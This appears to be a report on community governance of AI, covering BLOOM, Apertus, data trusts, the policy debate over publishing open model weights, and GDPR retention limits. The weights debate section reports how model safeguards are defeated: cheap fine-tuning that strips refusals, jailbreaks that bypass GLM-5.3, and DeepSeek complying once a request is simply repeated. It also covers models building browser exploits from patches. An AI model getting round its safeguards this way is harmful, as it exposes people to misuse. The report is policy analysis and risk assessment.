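| Clear boundaries around the resource and its members | Only approved teams have accounts | Anyone with a copy is a user |
| Rules on taking that fit local conditions and what members put in | Teams get hours according to need and contribution | Nothing to ration, but upkeep still needs contributors |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Users can vote on allocations | Contributors can vote on the next version |
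| Monitors who answer to the members | Logs record every job | Nobody can see private copies running |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | Lower priority, then suspension | Exclusion from the project, or a lawsuit |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel of users | A panel, if both sides accept it |
| Governments respect the right to organise | A cooperative or public charter | A foundation, or a licence that courts uphold |
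| Small groups nested in larger ones | Regional centres within a national one | Medical or language versions of a common model |

Boundaries, monitoring and penalties depend on being able to exclude people, so they largely stop working once model weights are public. People still have to document and host the weights and train the next version. Their labour is scarce, yet companies that contribute nothing can use the result for free. Shared weights are therefore more likely to be neglected than overused, unlike a shared pasture.

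Owners can control access to a dataset they keep on their own servers, but once they publish it, anyone can copy it, as with published weights. The supply of data can also shrink, because publishers who dislike how AI companies use their pages can block crawlers or charge for access. Copying damages benchmarks, unlike weights or datasets, because a high score is no longer evidence of ability once developers have trained on the questions. A community that runs a benchmark therefore has good reason to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

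Garrido-Merchán concludes that projects sharing only one resource are fragile and that durable ones share several. The first claim is persuasive, because a company that releases weights but keeps the data and hardware can keep its next model closed. There is less evidence for the second. Garrido-Merchán graded the institutions by personal judgement, calling the grading "a map, not a measurement", and the main example of a shared model, BLOOM, never had a successor.

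### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was a year-long research workshop that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started in 2021. The French state granted it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Its volunteers, mostly researchers, divided into working groups on data, model design, evaluation, ethics and law.

BLOOM's organisers began with a core list of languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide how the project processed them. This seems consistent with Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, because participants who wanted a say also had to contribute work. But it made the model's coverage depend on who took part. BLOOM's 46 languages include Wolof, Kinyarwanda and Chi Tumbuka, but not German, Russian or Japanese.

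The legal group wrote a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone use, change and share BLOOM but prohibits certain uses. The prohibited uses include giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. An agency that used BLOOM to stop someone's benefits without human involvement would breach the license. Anyone who shares the model must apply the same restrictions to those who receive it.

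BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model of the time. It had learned from about 366 billion tokens, so by the formula for training computation:

6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations

The larger Apertus model used 16 times as much. BLOOM was also trained on only two tokens per parameter. During its training, researchers at DeepMind showed that about 20 would make better use of the same computation, so BLOOM was too big for its data. It was expensive to run and weak for its size, and much smaller models soon outperformed it.

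The BigScience workshop ended as planned, and nobody took on a second BLOOM. Its working methods continued in BigCode, a similar collaboration set up by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, which collected program code and let programmers have theirs removed. Apertus later trained on data derived from that collection. BigScience also made it possible to measure BLOOM's carbon footprint properly, and the project's openness let outsiders check the result. Garrido-Merchán cites 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the electricity used in the final training run, or 50.5 tonnes with equipment and overheads, compared with an estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3. BLOOM's figure is low largely because the electricity came from French nuclear power.

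### Apertus

Salaried researchers worked on Apertus from the start. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on up to 4,096 chips of the centre's Alps supercomputer.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) sets out its data rules in unusual detail. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the data. The Apertus team looked up the files of the largest websites in its data as they stood in January 2025, then removed the blocked pages from collections going back to 2013, even if those pages had been open when first copied. This reduced the English text by about 8% and the multilingual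 text by about 4%.

Sites without such a file were included, so the rule treats silence as consent. It also leaves the choice to the site's owner, so someone who posted on another person's forum has no say. The team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but these filters do not remove names or life stories.

To stop the model reproducing its sources word for word, the developers left about 2% of the tokens out of the training objective, so that it was never trained to predict a whole passage. They tested this by planting passages from old books in the data, some of them 128 times. On average, the model reproduced these no better than passages that weren't in the data. It reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages nearly word for word, all from much-copied works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, where the method had failed because of small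 differences between versions.

Removing examples with restrictive licences from one set of training instructions lowered the average score on multilingual tests from 0.511 to 0.489.

The public has some influence over Apertus but cannot outvote the project's leaders. The researchers wrote an 11-article charter based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, surveyed Swiss residents about it, and used another language model to judge answers to controversial questions against the charter. The trade magazine Persönlich reported in *Lia Rumantscha* (October 2026) that Apertus had become much better at Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, and that the Romansh umbrella organisation said its own translation system had helped. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) described a deal that lets users of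 Lumo, an AI assistant from the privacy company Proton, volunteer feedback for the researchers. Apertus is a public service open to contributions, and it is held accountable mainly through the Swiss state.

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026, adding images, sound and a reasoning mode. People without suitable hardware can use it through a shared service described in Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported more than four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 derived models. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, including the personal papers that its migration office handles. A Singaporean project adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages because the project's developers needed to know exactly what data had gone into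 the model.

But Apertus is far behind the frontier models. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that likes and uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. His colleague said that version 1.5 still trails other open-weight models at tasks that require a series of independent actions. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found version 1.5 more useful than its predecessor but still lagging in faithfulness to its sources, and had not used it for clients. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That aim is sensible for a translation office, but it doesn't change who controls the frontier models.

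### Groups that control their own data

Some communities don't want to build a general-purpose model but do want to decide who may train on their data. In a data trust, people entrust their rights to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in their interest and can bargain for them collectively. Members of a data cooperative own it and vote on its rules, much as in a credit union. Garrido-Merchán notes that a trust's members may be able to leave but not to instruct the trustee, and that cooperatives lack the computing power to use the data they have pooled. Leaving a trust may also achieve little, because a model already trained on a member's recordings retains what it learned from them after she withdraws them.

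Indigenous organisations have gone furthest in making collective authority binding. Under the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), a people should govern data about itself, regardless of what the individuals in the dataset have agreed to. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada uses four principles of its own: ownership, control, access and possession. Possession makes the other three effective, because a group can refuse requests for data it holds but can only complain or sue once it has handed the data over.

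Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster owned by five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has kept possession in this sense. Kostakis and Tympas describe how it bought graphics chips at half price and trained its speech model locally with open source tools, so it did not need to give its recordings to a technology company. Anyone who wants the recordings has to accept its licence. The broadcaster has authority over its own archive, though it cannot stop a company from collecting Māori speech elsewhere, for instance from public videos.

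Groups without their own servers can get some of this control from the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where the people who supply data choose who may use it, for what purpose and on what terms. Kasia Odrozek presented it alongside Baack in a webinar for the OSI, *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, and argued that openness can mean documented origins and clear public rules rather than unrestricted access. That is much broader than the usual meaning of the word, and it seems clearer to say that some communities have good reasons not to be open.

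### Paying for the computing

The most serious objection to community-governed AI is that communities cannot afford it. Apertus gives a rough idea of the sums. If each chip sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second, about a third of its peak speed, training the larger model takes:

6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 5.8 million chip-hours

That is about two months on 4,096 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $12 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A small country, unlike a volunteer group, can afford that. The billion-dollar training runs that Elmqvist and colleagues had in mind cost more than 80 times as much.

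Public computing is the most practical answer so far to the shortage of computing power, since both BLOOM and Apertus depended on it. The EU has opened its shared supercomputers to AI developers, and the planners of the US National AI Research Resource proposed something similar for American researchers. Garrido-Merchán notes that officials decide who gets time on the American system. Public machines can therefore relieve the shortage without giving their users any power. Allocation is contentious even in Switzerland, because Apertus takes a significant share of the public capacity. Giving users seats on the allocation committee would cost very little compared with the machines.

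Federated training lets organisations train a model together without pooling their data. A coordinator sends the current model to each member, every member trains it on its own records, and the coordinator averages the results, giving more weight to members with more records. Suppose one hospital with 3,000 records moves a parameter to 0.8 and another with 1,000 records moves it to 0.4:

(3,000 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.4) ÷ 4,000 = 0.7

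Both hospitals continue from 0.7, and neither has seen the other's patients. This solves a privacy problem but does not reduce the total amount of computing, and whoever sets the training goal and the averaging rule still governs the project. A related idea is to train large models on computers that belong to many different owners. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), developers have concentrated on showing that this is feasible and have not yet rigorously compared its cost with that of ordinary data centres.

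Communities can also decide they do not need a giant model. Te Hiku's speech recogniser and Ticino's translator each do one job, and the people who depend on them can judge how well they work. EPFL's team has released 16 compact versions of Apertus for modest hardware. Small models will not find flaws in a bank's software as well as the strongest models do, so a community that wants that ability will have to buy it from a company or ask a government for it. For most public services, though, small models weaken the cost objection.

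### Openness as marketing

Companies that spend billions on models and then give them away have commercial reasons for doing so. Foster uses the term "strategic market openness" for giving away part of a technology to win users and shape the market around it. Baack cites Mark Zuckerberg's explanation that when Meta's tools become the industry standard, the company can easily absorb improvements that outsiders make. Critics accuse companies of openwashing when they claim the virtues of open source but keep the data and computing power to themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, supports the critics on this point, since its lowest scores are for data, the labour behind the data and computing power.

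A model released out of self-interest can still be useful. Foster expects competition for technological leadership to spread skills and technology to companies that could never have trained such models themselves. But users come to depend on a company that can stop releasing models whenever its strategy changes. A community that had the data and training code could then train models itself, if it could get the computing power.

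Public projects need outside checks too. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by an Irish research group, gave the new version's public summary of its training data a C for transparency. The summary states that the developers used crawlers but gives no details of how they used them. The team had published the code for rebuilding the first version's data, so this is a fault in one document rather than a sign of secrecy.

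### Who takes part

Volunteers are seldom typical of the people a model will affect. BigScience drew on researchers who had the time and spoke enough English to take part. Proton's customers care more about privacy than most people do. The Apertus team automatically separated controversial questions, which it would judge against the Swiss charter, from ordinary ones. It checked the results against 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL. Although these volunteers were colleagues, they agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items, and a wider group would probably have agreed on fewer.

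Defenders of community projects can fairly reply that a company's staff are no more representative, and that BLOOM served African languages that most commercial developers had ignored. Projects can also pay participants, reserve seats for neglected groups or choose some members by lot, as a citizens' assembly does. But under Ostrom's third principle, most people affected by the rules should have a say in them, and in AI these people are often not the contributors, or even the users. If a benefits office adopts an open model, the claimants have the most at stake. Few of them will join a developers' forum, so community governance of the model does not replace their rights against the office.

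### Rules that a copy can escape

Most open projects start with a few maintainers, who decide which changes enter the official version. Larger ones sometimes add elections. Debian's developers, for example, elect a leader every year and can overrule the leader by a general vote. AI projects have more often written charters, which depend on the maintainers' goodwill unless someone can appeal against a breach. Some blockchain projects let the holders of digital tokens vote, which favours whoever buys the most tokens. Allen and colleagues found no real adoption of such schemes in mainstream AI.

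A foundation can hold a project's name, money and servers so that no single company owns them, but that does not mean a community controls them. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models, to a new foundation whose first board came from Meta and other large technology companies. Baack still lists PyTorch among the company tools that open source AI depends on.

Licences are stronger than charters because a court can enforce them, at least in principle. Somebody must first discover the misuse, prove which model was involved and pay for a lawsuit, and many countries have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. BigScience was a temporary workshop and could not monitor how people used its model worldwide. Apertus has a simpler weakness. It carries Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, but people who download it from the official page must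 also accept a separate acceptable use policy. A contributor to *Apertus*, a discussion of version 1 on the OSI's forum, pointed out that someone who had accepted the policy could pass the model on under Apache 2.0 alone, and the policy would not bind the next user.

In ordinary software, the main check on maintainers is the fork, a copy that a new group develops separately. When volunteers working on the office software OpenOffice lost confidence in its new owner, Oracle, in 2010, they copied the code and continued developing it as LibreOffice. Volunteer labour can keep a forked program going, but adding new knowledge to a forked model requires paying for more training. For version 1.5, the Apertus team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens, 13% of the original amount. At the same assumed speed and rent, that training would cost another group about $1.6 million, which a university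 or a city could afford.

The freedom to fork also lets people escape rules that protect others. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can remove the safety training from Apertus by training it further, which is one reason they filtered the data beforehand. Requests to delete personal information are also hard to enforce. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the information page for the smaller model, the developers respond to such requests by updating their filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to download the new weights every six months but can't force them to. In the policy for version 1, the developers had promised to regularly provide a file for filtering deleted personal data out of the model's answers, but version 1.5 currently has no such filter.

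A community can still enforce its rules on anything a fork cannot copy: supercomputer time, recordings on a private server, the project's name and its members' future work. These controls are enough to deal with ordinary faults, because most users prefer a maintained version, but not when a single misused copy could do serious harm. A community therefore has to assess that danger before it publishes the weights.

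## Whether releasing model weights disperses power or spreads danger

That assessment mattered less while open models trailed far behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and offer access over the internet. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models, and promised to publish its weights. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and others made the opposing case in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)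 says Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run downloaded models, and Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it does not release.

### The case for release

Supporters of release argue that it is dangerous for a few people or organisations to control AI. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, presents open source AI as a way to spread power over the technology among more of the public. The letter's signatories argue that relying on a small number of closed models is also a security risk, because it creates a small number of points of failure. The export controls that cut the public off from Mythos and Fable in June gave them an example, since no such order could have cut off access to a model already running on people's own machines.

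How much power a release disperses depends partly on the size of the model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes. On data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just holding them takes:

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5, so at least 20 chips

A university or a city can rent that hardware, but few households can. Moonshot has its own reasons for sharing its weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a developer without enough hardware to serve every user can still extend its influence if others run its model. US export controls, a central restriction on hardware, have kept Chinese laboratories short of chips since 2022 and so made publishing weights more attractive.

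Release also lets outsiders check a model and compete with its maker. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that many teams examining an open model will find and fix more of its faults. This argument comes from open source software and only partly applies to models, because a programmer can find the faulty line in Linux's code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Researchers can still learn more from weights than from a chat window. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team whose work depends on access to weights, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Training data would also help, but Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

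The evidence on competition is stronger. AISI compared two models' costs on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At list prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, cost $6.12, a saving that is also available to attackers.

Whether defenders gain as much as attackers is more contested. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's additional argument that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei replied that attackers seem at least as likely as defenders to gain the advantage, especially in biology. Much depends on how long a defence takes. A software company can write one fix and send it to all its customers within days, whereas developing a vaccine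 and getting it to billions of people takes much longer. The signatories' claim is therefore plausible for software but weak for pandemics.

Supporters also argue that restriction only delays access. The letter warns that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas, and K3 came from a country where American rules don't apply. This is largely right, but a delay is valuable if people use the time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave vetted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September GLM-5.3, an open model with comparable skills, was available to everyone.

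### The case against release

Nobody can undo the release of model weights, and the letter concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. A closed developer that discovers a danger can tighten its filters, ban an account or withdraw the model. The publisher of an open model can offer a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

The discovery may well come late, because people keep improving a model after its release through further training and better software tools. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. A reassuring test result before release therefore doesn't guarantee the model will stay harmless.

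Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, are separate from the weights, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can reverse this. The Harvard chapter cites Palisade Research, a non-profit group, which put the cost of undoing this training in the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 at about $200. It also describes Llama 2 Uncensored, a modified copy that supplies a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo", which the original refused to give.

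The safeguards on newer open models are hardly better. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Government testers had similar results with other models. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyberattack tools. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

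These weaknesses matter most where one person can do enormous harm. Fraud and harassment grow with the number of people who misuse a model, so a few bad users among a million do limited damage. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, and then everyone else's good intentions would offer no protection. Most cyberattacks fall between these extremes, because they can be very expensive but victims can usually restore their systems.

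Keeping weights private does not remove the danger, as the break-ins that three closed developers disclosed in September show. A thief who copies a closed model's weights creates the same problem as a release, but without the benefit to honest users. The argument against release therefore also supports much better security at the companies that keep their weights private.

### The gap in late 2026

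A rule against release can delay access only by about as long as open models take to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that had matched each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

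The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. In July AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Moonshot's model comparable to one that Anthropic released in June.

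The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. All these figures compare models that the public can use, and companies may have stronger ones in private. At best, restricting open weights gains several months, which is long enough to repair much software but probably too short to protect the world against a new pathogen.

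### Marginal risk as a common test

Both sides can accept marginal risk as a test, because it does not assume that openness is good or bad in general:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out steps for estimating how much risk an open model adds. An assessor names a specific threat, establishes how much of it already exists and how well current defences cope, and gathers evidence of what the model adds. The assessor then asks how easily the defences could adapt and states the assumptions behind the answer. Most of the misuse studies examined in the paper had skipped some of these steps.

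Open models can help people attack users whose web browsers are out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Skilled attackers could already do this, but the model lets less skilled people attempt it and gives everyone else less time to update. Browser makers can respond by delivering fixes faster. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another open model of equal skill would add little to this threat.

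In biology, a model that explains how viruses spread adds almost nothing to what textbooks and search engines provide. A model that could coach an untrained person through difficult laboratory work would remove a barrier that textbooks leave in place, and developing a defence might take years. Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how much danger the model could add. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI went ahead with the release. The method is good because it tests the model an attacker could make as well as the one the developer releases, though test scores don't establish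 whether a novice using the model would succeed in a laboratory.

Marginal risk has a weakness when releases come in quick succession, because each becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each of ten releases raises the expected harm by 10%:

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

The harm has more than doubled, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. An assessor could detect the total increase by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

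Developers can also choose a baseline that makes a release look safer. Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it is less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models come with filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks, so a less capable open model can still be the most useful one available to a criminal. A fairer comparison is with what an attacker can already use freely.

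### Leaving dangerous material out of training

One way to reduce the marginal risk is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the safeguards has less to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove.

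The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a connected search engine. They were also small, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed.

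Moonshot's experiment used a model about 400 times larger. The company noticed, while training K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of Linux.

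According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81% and the original K3 33.3%. The removal therefore cancelled only a modest part of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

An attacker can try to restore the lost capability with further training, and K3.1 Pro's score of 81% is already a high starting point. Removing the security material still reduced the marginal risk. With that material, K3.1 Pro would have outscored DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open rival that scored 85.7% on the same test.

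Filtering probably worked less well for Moonshot because hacking overlaps so much with programming. A model that writes secure code has to recognise insecure code, and it can learn to do so from ordinary software. Specialist knowledge about pathogens is easier to separate from other material. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, after K3 had already learned a great deal. Filtering may therefore be most useful in biology, where a mistaken release could do the most lasting harm. In software, it also hinders defenders, who use the skill it removes to find flaws in their own systems.

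### Between publishing and withholding

A staged release opens access in steps, and it protects people only if a bad result at one step can stop the next. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February 2019 and the largest in November while it watched for misuse. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced a much quicker schedule, with the model available through Moonshot AI's own services from 23 October and the weights promised by 4 November. While a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can observe how people use it and still withdraw it. But Moonshot had set the deadline in advance, and AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came out more than a month after the weights.

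A developer can instead delay releasing the weights until defenders have caught up. Moonshot's principle of staying behind closed models that are at least three months old works roughly this way. Defenders found thousands of flaws in the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, but finding flaws does not repair them. The Firefox attacks worked because users had not received existing repairs. Tying the delay to the share of users who have installed the repairs would make more sense than setting a number of months. For a biological danger, the wait could last years, and a developer would find it hard to distinguish from a permanent refusal to release.

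Under vetted access, the developer keeps the weights and lets selected outsiders use the model. The Next Web describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for Mythos Preview, as the company's alternative to release. The scheme lets defenders use a powerful model without giving attackers a copy. It also lets a company decide who counts as a defender, and critics of Anthropic see its reluctance to publish weights as commercial self-interest. A public body with published criteria would be a fairer gatekeeper. It could also let researchers check the model by studying its weights on a secure public computer, without taking a copy away.

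A community can also decide not to publish a model's weights. Members could keep the model on their own servers, as Te Hiku Media does with its Māori recordings, and vote on whether to release it. Such a model would not be open source, and a volunteer project would struggle to protect the weights from theft.

Voting to withhold a model is more legitimate than voting to publish it, however. Withholding it denies outsiders only a benefit that the members created, whereas publishing a model that helps start an epidemic endangers billions of people who had no vote. Ostrom's principle that those affected should have a say in the rules suggests that a community should be free to refuse publication, but should need outside approval to publish a model that might cause mass harm.

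Amodei's proposal could supply that approval. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and supports exempting less capable models built by startups and academics. A community could filter dangerous biology from its data, run the model on its own servers while independent testers estimated the marginal risk, and then vote on release. The testers could block release only if they found a serious added danger, and they would have to publish their reasons as far as safety allowed. This would combine community governance with caution, but it would rely on a central authority for the hardest cases. Amodei accepts that China would have to take part and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible.

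Few existing community projects would face such a veto. Apertus was so far behind the frontier that publishing it added little to what attackers could already find. The open models closest to the frontier come from companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon, whose users have no vote on whether to publish. Releasing those models lets more people use powerful AI, but a few executives still decide whether to take the risk.

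## Data minimisation and limits on retention

The companies that decide whether to release a model also decide how much data to keep about its users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted that choice since 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the EU, including AI companies based elsewhere. Once a company has deleted data, that data cannot leak, and a regulator can enforce a deletion date without understanding the company's models.

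### Three principles in Article 5

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use them in ways that conflict with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Storage limitation forbids keeping them in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. A gym that takes a member's bank details for her monthly fee breaches purpose limitation if it sells them to a lender. It breaches data minimisation if it also demands to know her salary, and storage limitation if it still has those details ten years after she left.

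The GDPR does not specify how long organisations may keep personal data. Each organisation sets its own limits and must be able to justify them. If it cannot, a regulator can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits must be based on a definite purpose, because without one nobody can say how much data is necessary or when it is no longer needed.

People often confuse these principles with consent, security and anonymisation. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a company that has it must still collect no more than it needs. Security protects stored data, but even an encrypted archive is unlawful if the organisation has no reason to keep it. Anonymised data falls outside the GDPR, provided that nobody can reasonably identify the people in it. Replacing names with codes, known as pseudonymisation, often fails that test.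 In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. New York Times reporters soon identified a widow in Georgia from her searches.

### One conversation from collection to deletion

Suppose a mother in Dublin asks a chatbot to help her challenge a decision to stop her Child Benefit, and mentions her divorce and her son's asthma. Her message contains health data, which the GDPR protects more strongly, about a child who has not agreed to its use. The service needs her message to write the letter, but a strict minimisation rule would stop it from also demanding her date of birth, contacts or precise location. If the model ran on her own computer, the company would not need to collect anything.

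The company may then want to use the conversation to train its next model. She supplied it to get a letter written, so training is a new purpose. The GDPR requires the company to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect her. A strict rule would allow training on the conversation only if she had chosen to contribute it and the company had first removed identifying details.

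The company has probably made several copies of the conversation. One appears in the user's chat history, another may help staff detect abuse, and a third may be kept as an example for checking quality. Because each copy serves a different purpose, each should have its own deletion date, but a request to delete should apply to all of them. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. The FTC also said Amazon sometimes kept the written transcripts after parents asked it to delete recordings.

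Deleting data from backups is harder, because engineers copy whole systems at once and cannot easily remove one conversation from a backup. The UK's data protection regulator accepts that deleted data may remain in a backup until the next copy overwrites it, so long as nobody uses it in the meantime. A strict rule would set a short, fixed schedule for overwriting backups and require a list of deletions, so that engineers who restored an old backup could delete the same conversations again.

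Finally, the mother can ask the company to erase her data. The company can remove the entries from its databases, but any model it has trained on her conversation still exists. In 2021 the FTC made a photo app called Everalbum delete the facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A regulator would find it much harder to impose that penalty on a model that cost a billion dollars to train.

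### How retained conversations add up

The number of conversations a service holds depends on how many it takes in and how long it keeps them:

conversations held = conversations per day × days kept

A service with a million conversations a day and a 30-day limit holds:

1,000,000 × 30 = 30 million

Without a limit, after three years it holds:

1,000,000 × 1,095 ≈ 1.1 billion

With the limit, the total stops growing after the first month. But if the company keeps each backup for 90 days, a conversation it deletes on day 30 stays in the last backup until day 120, so the company holds 120 million conversations, including those in backups.

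A longer archive also reveals more about each person. Someone who has one conversation a day with the service would have 30 conversations exposed if records are kept for 30 days, and 1,095 if they are kept for three years, which is enough to show a pregnancy, a new job or a failing marriage.

Every conversation a company stores can be exposed in a breach. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. Courts and police can also demand stored conversations, and a company can change its policy on any it has not deleted. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer apps to let it train on their chats, and extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed.

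A retention limit protects less against an intruder who stays in the system. One who copied everything on the first day and kept copying for 60 more days would leave with 90 million conversations despite the 30-day rule.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced them, and feared that people who used ChatGPT to get round its paywall were deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but now had to keep these chats indefinitely for both free and paying consumers. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts forbade OpenAI to store their data.

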